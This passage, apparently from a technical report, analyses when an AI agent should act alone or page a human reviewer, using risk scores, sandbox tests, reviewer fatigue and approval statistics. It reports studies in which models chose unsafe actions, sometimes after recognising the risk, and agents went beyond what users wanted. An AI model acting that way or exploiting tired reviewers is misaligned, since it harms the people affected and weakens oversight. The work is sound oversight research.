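A reviewer lowers expected harm only if the agent asks, so oversight should not reduce the estimated harm of acting alone. The list also omits the probability that the action fails, which the operator has to estimate separately.

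### Adding up scores

AURA, a framework with a similar name but different authors, condenses many risks into one number. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, have a language model rate an action between 0 and 1 on dimensions such as privacy, consent and reversibility. It does so for each relevant context, such as an untrusted website. People can correct the ratings, and the system stores them for reuse. The overall score is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100:

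$$\gamma=100\times\frac{\sum_d u_d\sum_c v_{c,d}\,s_{c,d}}{\sum_d u_d}$$

Here $s_{c,d}$ is the rating on dimension $d$ in context $c$, $u_d$ is the weight of the dimension, and $v_{c,d}$ is the weight of the context within it. With the sample thresholds, the agent runs an action that scores below 30, applies safeguards between 30 and 60, and hands the decision to a person from 60 upwards. (Another example in the same paper blocks the action at 60 instead, which for a gate is a different decision.)

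Satta Chiris and Mishra illustrate the method with an agent that signs up for websites. Submitting a form on an untrusted site scores 58, based on ratings that include 0.80 for consent and 0.55 for reversibility. The agent therefore confirms the e-mail address and the user's identity before submitting the form. They give no figures on how often high-scoring actions do harm or low-scoring ones turn out to be safe.

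A weighted average can hide a single severe risk. If an action rates 0.1 on four equally weighted dimensions and 1.0 on reversibility, its score is 28 and it runs automatically, although nobody could undo it. To catch such cases, Satta Chiris and Mishra also compute how unevenly the risk is spread. This action would score 72 on their concentration scale from 0 to 100, and they recommend a targeted review for actions like it. But the sample thresholds use only the average, so the operator has to add a rule for concentrated risk.

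The choice of weights can have the same effect. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest, as one possible split, giving 50 percent of the weight to universal dimensions such as accountability and fairness, 40 percent to the rules of the field and 10 percent to risks specific to the action. Under that split, a restart with the worst possible rating on its own operational risks and zero on everything else would score 10.

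Probability and severity should also be multiplied rather than added. An action rated 0.5 on both has the same sum as one rated 0.9 and 0.1, but the products are 0.25 and 0.09. Wall reproduces a US Army table that adds the two, with unexplained weights of 0.4 for likelihood and 0.6 for severity. The table gives the same score, 2.8, to a catastrophe that almost never happens and a marginal loss that is highly likely.

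### Ratings from a language model

An operator can also skip the dimensions and ask a language model directly how dangerous an action is. Given only a description of the action and its circumstances, the model returns a number or a label. This takes almost no preparation, but nobody can check the calculation behind the answer.

Satta Chiris and Mishra review the weaknesses of such ratings, even though their own system depends on them. Models can give different answers when the same situation is worded differently, handle uncertainty poorly and make mistakes in multi-step reasoning, which is needed to trace a failure from one service to the next. Satta Chiris and Mishra conclude that language models alone cannot provide reliable or accountable risk ratings in most contexts. Storing ratings makes them more consistent but repeats any mistake in the original rating. Models also tend to be overconfident,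 so asking one how sure it is of its rating is only a partial check.

AURA-Eval offers indirect evidence, since it tests what models do rather than how they score risks. Shang and colleagues took 157 records of agents at work, changed one risk mechanism at a time and asked 20 models for the next step. In one variation, the user still wants a computer shut down at midnight, but the computer is now running an intensive-care monitor instead of video-editing software. When there was a safe way to do what the user asked, the leading commercial models chose an unsafe action in 5 to 7 percent of cases. When there was no safe way, they did so in 27 to 40 percent of cases, and general open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so in 58 to 83 percent.

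Oversight had a particularly large effect. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance to review an action before it ran, 52.3 percent of the cases that had been safe became unsafe. Some of this follows from the change itself, because a deletion that is safe behind a confirmation prompt is no longer safe without one. But a careful agent would have noticed that the prompt was gone and asked first. Models that recognised a risk in their reasoning generally acted more safely, but some went ahead anyway. A model that rates risk well may therefore fail to act on its own rating, so a separate gate has to apply it.

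### Trying the action in a sandbox

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, which checks repairs to applications made of many small services before allowing them. A language model proposes repairs from a list of five types, including restarts and returning to an earlier configuration. GuardedAct tries each repair in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where a mistake does no harm. In this simplified copy, stand-ins for the services replay the last five minutes of measurements. GuardedAct then follows the repair's effects through the connected services for 60 simulated seconds.

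A service counts as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50 percent longer than before, or its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. The blast radius is

$$R=\sum_s w(s)\,d(s)$$

where $w(s)$ is the service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and $d(s)$ is the fraction of the simulated minute that it spends degraded. The sum covers services up to three connections away from the target. GuardedAct then combines the blast radius with a reversibility score $r$:

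$$\text{rollback confidence}=1-\frac{R}{R_{\max}}\,(1-r)$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest blast radius among the repairs being considered for that incident. At the default threshold, the repair runs if its rollback confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise goes to a person. Cai and colleagues set the reversibility scores using 30 hand-labelled recoveries, with 0.90 for returning to an earlier configuration and 0.10 for a restart.

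These formulas have some odd consequences. A return to an earlier configuration always gets a rollback confidence of at least 0.9, so it runs without review even if the simulation predicts that it would degrade every service within reach. A restart runs only if its blast radius is less than about 44 percent of the largest among the proposals. A restart with a blast radius of 0.9 gets a rollback confidence of 0.10 if it is the only proposal, and goes to a person. If the model also proposes an action with a blast radius of 3, the restart's rollback confidence rises to 0.73 and it runs, although nothing about the restart has changed. Dividing by a fixed blast radius instead of the largest proposed one would avoid this.

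Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a sample social network, with 100 trials for each of five artificial faults.

| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Healthy services degraded | Average recovery time | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Language model limited to five repair types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
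| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35.0% |

Limiting the model to five types of repair accounts for more than half of the fall in damage, even without the sandbox. The sandbox adds 8.2 seconds on average, which would cost about 27 dollars in the payment example. It is worth that cost if it prevents even a small part of the 2,000 dollars of expected harm.

The figures for recovery are harder to interpret. The table has no do-nothing baseline, so it doesn't show how many faults would have cleared anyway. A recovery also counted only if it came within five minutes, which leaves a person little time to answer a page. The results conflict on whether a looser gate helps. Removing the gate lowered recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points because risky repairs caused new failures. But when Cai and colleagues loosened the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3, recovery rose from 65 to 94 percent, while the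 harm rate rose from below 2 percent to 12 percent.

A sandbox also misses any harm it doesn't simulate. GuardedAct measures speed, errors and throughput, so it would not detect the corrupted payments in the restart example if the service looked healthy afterwards. Cai and colleagues note that a repair aimed at the wrong service can pass the test too. Such a repair may do no harm, but it has no benefit, which GuardedAct doesn't estimate.

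### Turning a score into dollars

An AURA score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent chance of harm, or twice the harm of a score of 30. GuardedAct's $d(s)$ is a share of simulated time, although Cai and colleagues describe it as a probability. A service that is certain to slow down for 15 seconds gets 0.25, which does not measure how often it would slow down in reality. GuardedAct also labels blast radii low, medium or high by dividing the values from 50 past incidents into thirds, so about a third would be "high" even if none of the repairs had done any damage.

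Putting such a score into the gate's formula gives something like 5,400 − 58λ. The weight $\lambda$ would then have to both convert points into dollars and express the organisation's caution, so nobody could tell whether a given value was reasonable. Before using the scores in the formula, the operator needs to find out how much harm each one represents.

One way is to group past actions by score and record the damage they did. Suppose 1,000 actions scored below 30, and two of them did an average of 1,000 dollars of damage. The expected harm in this group is 2 dollars per action. Among 1,000 actions that scored between 30 and 60, 20 did an average of 5,000 dollars of damage, or 100 dollars per action. Among 100 actions that scored above 60, ten did an average of 20,000 dollars of damage, or 2,000 dollars per action. The gate can use these amounts as $H$. An increase from 50 to 70 points multiplies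 the expected harm by 20, which the scores alone don't show.

The highest group is the least reliable because most of its actions go to a reviewer, who stops some of the worst, so the actions left in the log make unreviewed action look safer than it is. The conversion can also go out of date. Cai and colleagues warn that calibration on past incidents must be rechecked when the types of incident or the traffic change.

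### Risk matrices and their defenders

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a label such as low, medium or high, or a colour from green to red. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent. Very different risks can get the same label, and a smaller risk can get a higher label than a larger one. Different users may also give the same risk opposite ratings, and reviewers of agent actions disagree in much the same way.

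Cox found that risk matrices can be worse than guessing when severe events are rare and mild ones common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains his example, in which frequency falls steadily as severity rises. Suppose the two always add up to 0.75, and the matrix divides each scale into low and high at 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 is rated medium because its frequency is high, but its risk, severity times frequency, is only 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low, but its risk is 0.14. In this example, every hazard rated medium has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low.

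Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) gives the geometric reason. Combinations of likelihood and severity with the same expected harm lie on a falling curve, but the borders between cells are horizontal or vertical, so they cannot follow it. Cox therefore required only a few basic properties, such as every red risk being larger than every green one. In a three-by-three matrix with three colours, only one colouring has all of these properties. Its bottom row and left column are green, its top right cell is red and the rest are yellow.

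This would be a poor gate, because if the likelihood scale has three equal steps from 0 to 1, the bottom row covers every probability up to one third. A restart with a 10 percent chance of damage would be green however many payments it could corrupt. Most organisations would want a person to review that restart, but colouring the cell red would break the agreement with expected harm elsewhere in the matrix. Many matrices lack this agreement anyway. A review from the Society of Petroleum Engineers found that most of the papers it examined contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

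Defenders of matrices see them as a way to decide what to look at first. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them as a screening tool for finding the issues that need treatment soonest. Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, argues that critics test badly designed matrices in isolation, whereas competent users combine them with other evidence and evaluate each risk before spending money on it. He also objects that hardly anyone uses a matrix with only two rows and columns. (His article promotes risk-assessment software.)

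Vatanpour and colleagues give this defence some support. They tested a matrix on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, among which the more severe ones were rarer. The matrix correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones, although the low group covered a thousandfold range. Reversals appeared only after they added invented hazards that followed the same trend. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. The case for using matrices to communicate risk is weaker. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* found in two randomised experiments with 2,699 participants that matrices were not always better than plain text.

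These defences assume that a person thinks about each risk after the matrix has ranked it. An automated gate that runs every action with a green label has no such step, so the label alone determines whether those actions run. A ranking can still help to order the requests waiting for an engineer, but choosing between acting and asking requires the size of the harm, which a ranking doesn't give.

### Harms too rare to appear in the log

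Suppose that one restart in a thousand also destroys the payment records, at a cost of two million dollars. This adds 2,000 dollars to the expected harm, as much as all the ordinary damage. At $\lambda=1$, acting is now worth about 1,400 dollars and asking is worth about 2,500 (if the engineer catches these cases as often as the others), so the agent should ask. But there is roughly a three in four chance that a log of 300 restarts contains no case of lost payment records. An operator who estimates the probability from such a log will put it at zero, and the gate will restart the service without asking.

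An upper bound avoids treating "never seen" as "impossible". If an event has probability $p$, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

so 300 restarts without a disaster rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any probability above about 1 percent. The bound is ten times the true figure here. Using it in the formula adds 20,000 dollars of expected harm to acting and 4,000 to asking, which makes both worse than doing nothing. At $\lambda=1$, acting is better than asking only if the rare disaster adds less than 625 dollars, and the operator would need about 9,600 clean restarts to show that.

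Limiting the damage is much quicker than collecting so much evidence. If the agent restarts one of the service's fifty copies first and stops at any sign of lost records, the largest possible loss might fall to a fiftieth, or 40,000 dollars. Given the same 300 clean restarts, the extra expected harm is then below 400 dollars, and the agent can act without asking as long as restarting one copy at a time doesn't prolong the outage much.

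The bound holds only if future restarts resemble those in the log. A new version of the payment program could make a disaster more likely, so the count of clean restarts should start over when the version changes. The log also makes restarts look safer than they are if engineers avoided them whenever the records looked fragile, or if nobody connected records that went missing weeks later with the restart that destroyed them.

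## What a human review costs and what it catches

In the restart example, a page costs 300 dollars and the engineer stops 80 percent of the restarts that would do damage. Both figures depend on her workload. A page costs more when other requests are waiting for her, and she is likely to look less closely at her fiftieth request of the night than at her first.

### The price of one page

If the engineer's time costs 120 dollars an hour and a review takes 15 minutes, the work itself accounts for only 30 of the 300 dollars a night page costs. The other 270 are for the interruption, which means broken sleep and a slow morning. An organisation that counts only salary would put the night page at a tenth of its real cost.

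The 1,800 dollars lost while the agent waits for her answer depend on the fault, so a cheaper reviewer would not reduce the loss.

A page can also hold up a different request. Suppose there is an even chance that a second fault of the same kind needs the engineer while she is busy with the first, and that it then waits an extra five minutes. Each minute costs 180 dollars in expected benefit, so the expected loss is 450 dollars. If $K$ stands for this burden on other requests, asking is better than acting when

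$$\lambda\,q\,H_{\text{act}}>C+D+K$$

and the border between acting and asking rises from a risk weight of 1.31 to 1.59. $K$ is easy to miss, because the loss appears in the record of the second fault.

Coding agents need much shorter reviews, but far more of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. 9,280 ran in a sandbox without approval, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers took a median of 16 seconds per decision with a bare prompt and 33 seconds with a more informative one. At those speeds, 720 approvals would take between three and seven hours.

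Many developers find supervising agents demanding even when the agents save them work overall. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 83 percent said that agents reduced their workload. But 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as tracking changes across files, as very or extremely demanding.

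### When requests form a queue

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, calculate what a queue adds to the cost of asking a person. In their model, a program decides most cases alone and sends the rest to reviewers who can finish only so many per minute. Each case has a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1. The program's reliability changes over time, and during what they call drift, the same score means a larger expected loss, as it might after a software release that makes old repairs work less often.

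They prove that the program should send a case to the reviewers when

$$c_{\text{auto}}(s,\theta)\;\ge\;c_h+\bigl[V(n+1,\theta)-V(n,\theta)\bigr]$$

The left side is the expected loss if the program decides the case alone, given its score $s$ and the current state of drift $\theta$. On the right, $c_h$ is the fixed cost of one review. $V(n,\theta)$ is the expected total of all future costs, with later costs counting for less, when $n$ cases are with the reviewers and the program makes the best possible decisions from then on. The bracket is therefore the amount by which one more case raises future costs, including the case's own wait and the extra wait for later cases. Economists call this a shadow price because it is a real cost that nobody pays as a fee. In the restart example, $c_h$ corresponds to $C$ and the bracket to $D+K$.

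An extra case delays more of the others when the queue is long, so the bracket grows with $n$ and a case needs a higher risk score to be worth a review. A restart that justifies paging someone on a quiet night may not justify it when six requests are already waiting.

Drift raises the expected loss from deciding alone, which favours asking. It also raises the number of cases expected to need review soon, which makes each place in the queue more valuable and favours acting alone. Wang and Rachev prove that the program should ask more often during drift only if the first effect is at least as large as the second. They consider this typical where an error is far more harmful than a delay. It is less certain in a live outage, where the delay can be several times as harmful as the page itself.

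Their simulation shows how much the queue can matter. Ten cases arrive per minute, and five reviewers each finish 1.2 per minute. (Wang and Rachev give the total capacity as 7.5, but five times 1.2 is 6.) A review costs 2. A case with score $s$ has an expected loss of $50s^2$ when the program is stable and $100s^2$ during drift, which is present a fifth of the time. When the program is stable, a gate that ignored the queue would send a case to review whenever $50s^2$ exceeded 2, that is, at any score above 0.2. With their distribution of scores, reviewers would then receive about 6.6 cases a minute, more than they can handle. If a place in the queue cost another 6, the threshold would rise to 0.4 and reviewers would receive only 2.3 cases a minute. During drift, the threshold would fall to 0.28 and they would receive twice as many.

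Wang and Rachev compare a fixed threshold, a threshold that responds only to the queue, and one that responds to both the queue and drift.

| Threshold | Average total cost | Average number of cases with reviewers | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Responds to the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Responds to the queue and drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Almost all of the 55 percent saving comes from responding to the queue. Responding to drift as well saves little more, but it nearly halves the severe errors.

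But the fixed threshold was a weak baseline. An average of 0.22 cases means the five reviewers were idle about 96 percent of the time, although Wang and Rachev say the threshold caused massive queues. A fixed threshold of 0.3 would have sent the reviewers 4.2 cases a minute. For that threshold, the standard formula for a queue with five servers gives a total cost of about 23 per minute, which is lower than any figure in the table. Either the simulation's best policy was not optimal or Wang and Rachev calculated its costs differently. The simulation is therefore poor evidence of how much a flexible threshold saves.

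They also show that no threshold can make up for a team that is too small. Suppose an organisation's safety rules require three reviews an hour in normal times and nine during drift, which is present a fifth of the time. The average is 4.2 reviews an hour. If the team can do only four, the backlog will grow without limit unless the organisation breaks its own rules, hires more reviewers or takes on less work.

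### How often people approve

Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers never make mistakes, which is hard to believe given how often people approve coding agents' requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93 percent of permission prompts according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

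The engineer's approval rate isn't enough to calculate her catch rate, which also depends on how many requests were bad. Suppose ten requests in a hundred would do damage and she never refuses a good one. If she approves 93 of the hundred, she has stopped seven of the ten bad ones, for a catch rate of 0.7. If she approves 97, her catch rate is only 0.3. But if just three of the hundred were bad, approving 97 could mean that she caught them all.

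Other figures suggest many approvals are habitual. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The Codex developers found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action.

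Developers who read agents' code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving agents' actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of developers said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among those who carefully read most or all of the code that agents wrote, the figure was still 61 percent. It was 70 percent among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43 percent among those who did not. Heavy use could explain both knowing of a problem and approving without close review, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. All of these figures are self-reported.

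A person can approve every action automatically and still watch what the agent does. New users approve every action automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, according to Anthropic usage data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users do this more often, but Wu and colleagues note that these users also interrupt the agent more often. Someone watching an agent rewrite a program over half an hour can stop it when it goes wrong, but a database deletion may finish before anyone can react.

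### How much reviewers catch

A reviewer's catch rate can be measured by inserting a request that the reviewer ought to refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

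This is the most direct evidence on tired reviewers of coding agents, but it may make them look worse than they are. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, unlike an engineer paged about her own payment service. Anthropic also used the result to support making its automated check the default, and it does not report whether it randomized the number of prompts before the dangerous one. If it did not, people who click through prompts quickly may be overrepresented among those who had already answered 50.

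The volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues did better, refusing 45 percent of harmful proposals even with a bare prompt. But reviewing was their whole task and half of the proposals were harmful, so they had much more reason to expect trouble than an engineer who sees one harmful request in a hundred.

Two known tendencies fit these results. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes with repeated warnings, most of which don't matter. Automation bias is trusting a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. A clearer display can make automation bias worse. Hossain and colleagues cite a study in which a new interface helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

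### The restart with a tired reviewer

Suppose the engineer's catch rate has fallen from 0.8 to 0.3. If the agent asks, the expected harm is now 0.1 × 0.7 × 20,000, or 1,400 dollars, so asking is worth 3,300 − 1,400λ, where λ is the risk weight. Asking is better than acting only if λ is above 3.5, and better than doing nothing only if λ is below about 2.4. No value of λ satisfies both conditions, so asking is never the best choice.

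| Catch rate | Range of λ in which asking is best |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.31 to 8.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.75 to 4.13 |
| 0.5 | 2.10 to 3.30 |
| 0.4 | 2.63 to 2.75 |
| 0.3 | none |

The lowest useful catch rate is easy to calculate. Asking has its best chance where acting and doing nothing are equally good, which is where the weighted harm $\lambda H_{\text{act}}$ equals the benefit of acting, $B_{\text{act}}$. Leaving aside $K$, the condition for asking becomes

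$$q>\frac{C+D}{B_{\text{act}}}$$

For the restart, the catch rate needed to justify asking is 2,100 divided by 5,400, or about 0.39. Most of this comes from the delay. If the engineer answered instantly, a catch rate of 0.06 would be enough to make asking the best choice for some organisations. If her time cost nothing but she still took ten minutes, she would need a catch rate above 0.33.

Even a poor reviewer can therefore be worth asking about something that can wait. At the 13.6 percent that Anthropic measured, asking is worthwhile only if the page and the delay together cost less than about 730 dollars. Asking about the restart would cost more than that, but asking about a request to delete old backups might not, because it can wait until she is at her desk.

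When the engineer is too tired to help, whether the gate should let the agent restart the service depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda=2$, acting alone is still worth 1,400 dollars, so the agent restarts the service without her. At $\lambda=5$, acting alone is worth minus 4,600 dollars, so the agent should leave the fault alone, though it should ask her if she is rested.

### A simulation of reviewers who tire

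If each review makes the next one less reliable, asking a person about every action could let more harm through than asking about only some. Emre Turan simulated this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 possible actions by coding agents. Turan deliberately chose many hard cases, including 54 ambiguous ones, such as installing a software package, and 12 that look alarming but are harmless. Turan alone labelled the 125 actions, calling 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 so dangerous that the agent should never run them. The simulation then assigns a cost to each decision.

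| Turan's label | Cost if the agent acts alone | Cost if the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Simple rules gave clear cases a risk score from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the rest. The gate asked a person about every action that scored at or above a chosen threshold. With the smaller of two models, the policy with the lowest total cost was to ask about almost everything. This is largely because letting through one action that should be blocked has a cost of 50, while asking about all 42 safe actions has a total cost of only 42.

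Turan also had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules, to test whether they would agree on the labels. The agreement mentioned earlier (κ = 0.52) is therefore between versions of one model, not between people. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The majority of the three matched Turan's own label 74 percent of the time. These figures measure how much a model's answers vary with its instructions and may be a poor guide to how much engineers disagree.

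In the simulation, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first. After a set number of reviews, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20 percent. The gate can therefore fail by sending too few actions for review, so that dangerous ones run unreviewed, or by sending so many that the reviewer approves dangerous ones.

| Reviews before tiring | Escalation rate that lets least danger through | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when the gate asks about everything |
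|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and the result follows from it. A reviewer who never tired would let the least danger through if the gate escalated every action. Turan acknowledges this limitation and proposes measuring the curve with real reviewers. The best escalation rates are also specific to this set of actions, two thirds of which are dangerous by Turan's labels. A service in which one action in fifty is dangerous would need a much lower rate. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in six even early in a session. Attackers can also exploit an overloaded reviewer.

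The simulation does show how to put a dollar value on attention. Suppose the engineer is getting tired, so each review lowers her catch rate by two percentage points, and she will have to review ten more restarts like the one in the example before morning. An unnecessary review now adds 0.02 × 2,000, or 40 dollars, of expected harm to each of those restarts. At $\lambda=1$ the total is 400 dollars, which is more than the page itself costs. $K$ should include this amount, along with the delay to other requests.

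Turan credits two earlier methods with the main ideas. DeCCaF, from 2024, assigns cases to several experts with different error rates and limits how many each one receives. FALCON, from 2026, models the expert's accuracy as falling with fatigue, using curves based on psychological research. Both extend learning to defer, which otherwise treats the expert as always available and always equally accurate.

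When the number of reviews is limited, the gate should use them for the faults where asking adds the most value. Suppose the engineer can handle two more requests tonight, and asking about four different faults would be worth $2,500, $900, $600 and $100 more than the best alternative. Without the limit, the gate should page her about all four. With it, the gate should page her about the first two and choose between acting and doing nothing for the others. In practice the requests arrive one at a time, so the gate has to estimate whether a more valuable one is likely to come later.

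### Getting more out of each review

Reviewers miss problems partly because of how approval prompts present requests. Hossain and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the same request. In one example, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent has copied raw invoice data into the file it asks to send. The recipient and the file name look fine, so a bare prompt gives the reviewer no way to spot the problem.

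| What the reviewer sees | Harmful proposals refused | Harmless proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging it may have helped too, but with 20 people per version, the difference between the last two is uncertain and could be zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, each of these two versions had 7 harmful approvals out of 30.

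If an engineer performed like these volunteers, whether the gate should ask her about the restart would depend on how the request was presented. At $\lambda=2$, asking her with the short description would be worth about 800 dollars, less than the 1,400 from acting alone. Asking with the most informative version would be worth about 1,780 dollars, after subtracting the cost of the extra 17 seconds of outage and the good restarts she refuses by mistake. But the volunteers found the informative versions much more demanding, scoring their workload at 43 or 44 out of 100 instead of 27, so some of the gain could disappear as she tires over a long night.

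Grouping decisions can also save attention. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, describe agents that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. People seem to engage with plans, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of them, compared with 3 percent of individual prompts. But many of those rejections may be about taste and not safety, and reviewing a plan cannot catch problems that arise only once the work starts.

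Batching requests would also spread the cost of an interruption, but it rarely suits a live fault. Sending a restart request in the same page as another request saves the 270 dollars that a separate interruption would cost. Each minute of waiting costs 180 dollars, so holding the request for more than a minute and a half loses more than it saves.

More staff shorten the queue and let people rest. At $\lambda=2$, a second engineer who raises the catch rate from 0.3 to 0.8 increases the value of handling each such fault from 1,400 to 2,500 dollars, so adding her is worth up to 1,100 dollars per fault. At $\lambda=1$ she adds nothing for this fault, because the agent should restart the service without asking either engineer.

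An organisation can also have a second program screen the requests. In OpenAI's snapshot, an automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions and refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases, so three requests reached the user. Wang, Li and Tian considered screening by risk the only approach claimed to combine few interruptions with high security, and they found no product using it. That finding seems out of date, since OpenAI's reviewer was in use by April 2026 and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar check released in March.

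Screening requests improves human review only if the dangerous ones still reach the reviewer. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) draws this conclusion from a simulation of approval prompts, again with an assumed fatigue curve. Anthropic found that its screening program let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases Anthropic examined, the program usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, such as the servers behind a payment service.

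## Risk limits, penalties and the weight that connects them

An organisation can control how cautious its agent is with either a risk weight λ or a limit on expected harm. A manager who has no opinion on whether λ should be 1 or 2 can still understand a limit such as "no more than 500 dollars of expected harm a night". Once an operator has set a limit, they can calculate the corresponding weight.

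With a weight, the gate maximises $B-\lambda H$. With a limit, it solves

$$\max\;B\quad\text{subject to}\quad H\le\varepsilon$$

Here, $B$ is the benefit minus the cost of review. A gate that uses a risk weight can assess each incident separately, but under a risk limit, whether the agent may restart a service at two in the morning depends on how much of the limit the night's other incidents will use.

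### Four incidents and one limit

Suppose four incidents happen in one night, and in each the agent can act alone or ask an engineer. The numbers are invented, except those for the third incident, which is the payment restart from the earlier example.

| Incident | Benefit gained by acting instead of asking | Expected harm added | Benefit per dollar of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear a cache | $600 | $100 | 6.00 |
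| 2. Move traffic to a spare server | $900 | $300 | 3.00 |
| 3. Restart the payment service | $2,100 | $1,600 | 1.31 |
| 4. Restart a database | $400 | $800 | 0.50 |

The organisation allows 500 dollars of expected harm beyond what asking about all four incidents would cause. The best plan uses this allowance where it brings the most benefit per dollar of expected harm. Incidents 1 and 2 use 400 dollars. The remaining 100 dollars is a sixteenth of what incident 3 would use, so the agent restarts the payment service without asking with probability 1/16 and otherwise pages the engineer. The total gain is 600 + 900 + 131, or about 1,631 dollars.

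The same answer comes from a method named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. Let $x_i$ be the probability that the agent acts alone in incident $i$, $b_i$ the benefit it gains by doing so and $h_i$ the expected harm it adds. The Lagrangian moves the limit into the objective and charges λ for each dollar above it:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,\lambda)=\sum_i b_i x_i-\lambda\Bigl(\sum_i h_i x_i-\varepsilon\Bigr)=\lambda\varepsilon+\sum_i(b_i-\lambda h_i)\,x_i$$

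For a given λ, the term $\lambda\varepsilon$ is constant, so the gate maximizes the total by acting when $b_i>\lambda h_i$ and asking when $b_i<\lambda h_i$. This is the gate's usual rule with a risk weight, and the gate can again decide each incident separately.

If a plan keeps to the limit, the amount in the large bracket is zero or negative, so the plan's Lagrangian is at least as high as its benefit. For any given λ, no permitted plan can therefore gain more than the highest Lagrangian among all plans. The right λ is the one that makes this upper bound lowest. Here it is 1.3125, which gives a bound of 656 + 469 + 506, or 1,631 dollars. The plan above gains that much, so no permitted plan can do better.

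λ is also the benefit gained from loosening the limit by one unit. With a limit of 501 dollars instead of 500, the agent could restart the payment service slightly more often, which would be worth 2,100 ÷ 1,600, or 1.31 dollars. This is a shadow price, like the price of a place in the review queue, except that here the scarce resource is permitted harm. It depends on how tight the limit is.

| Limit on added harm | Price of risk (λ) |
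|---|---|
| Below $100 | 6.00 |
| $100 to $400 | 3.00 |
| $400 to $2,000 | 1.31 |
| $2,000 to $2,800 | 0.50 |
| Above $2,800 | 0 |

Above 2,800 dollars the agent acts alone in all four incidents anyway, so loosening the limit gains nothing. The price lets managers check a limit they chose by feel. With a limit of 50 dollars, they give up six dollars of benefit for each dollar of expected harm they avoid at the margin. With a limit of 2,400, they accept a dollar of harm for 50 cents of benefit. (Who should choose ε and λ is a matter for the next section.)

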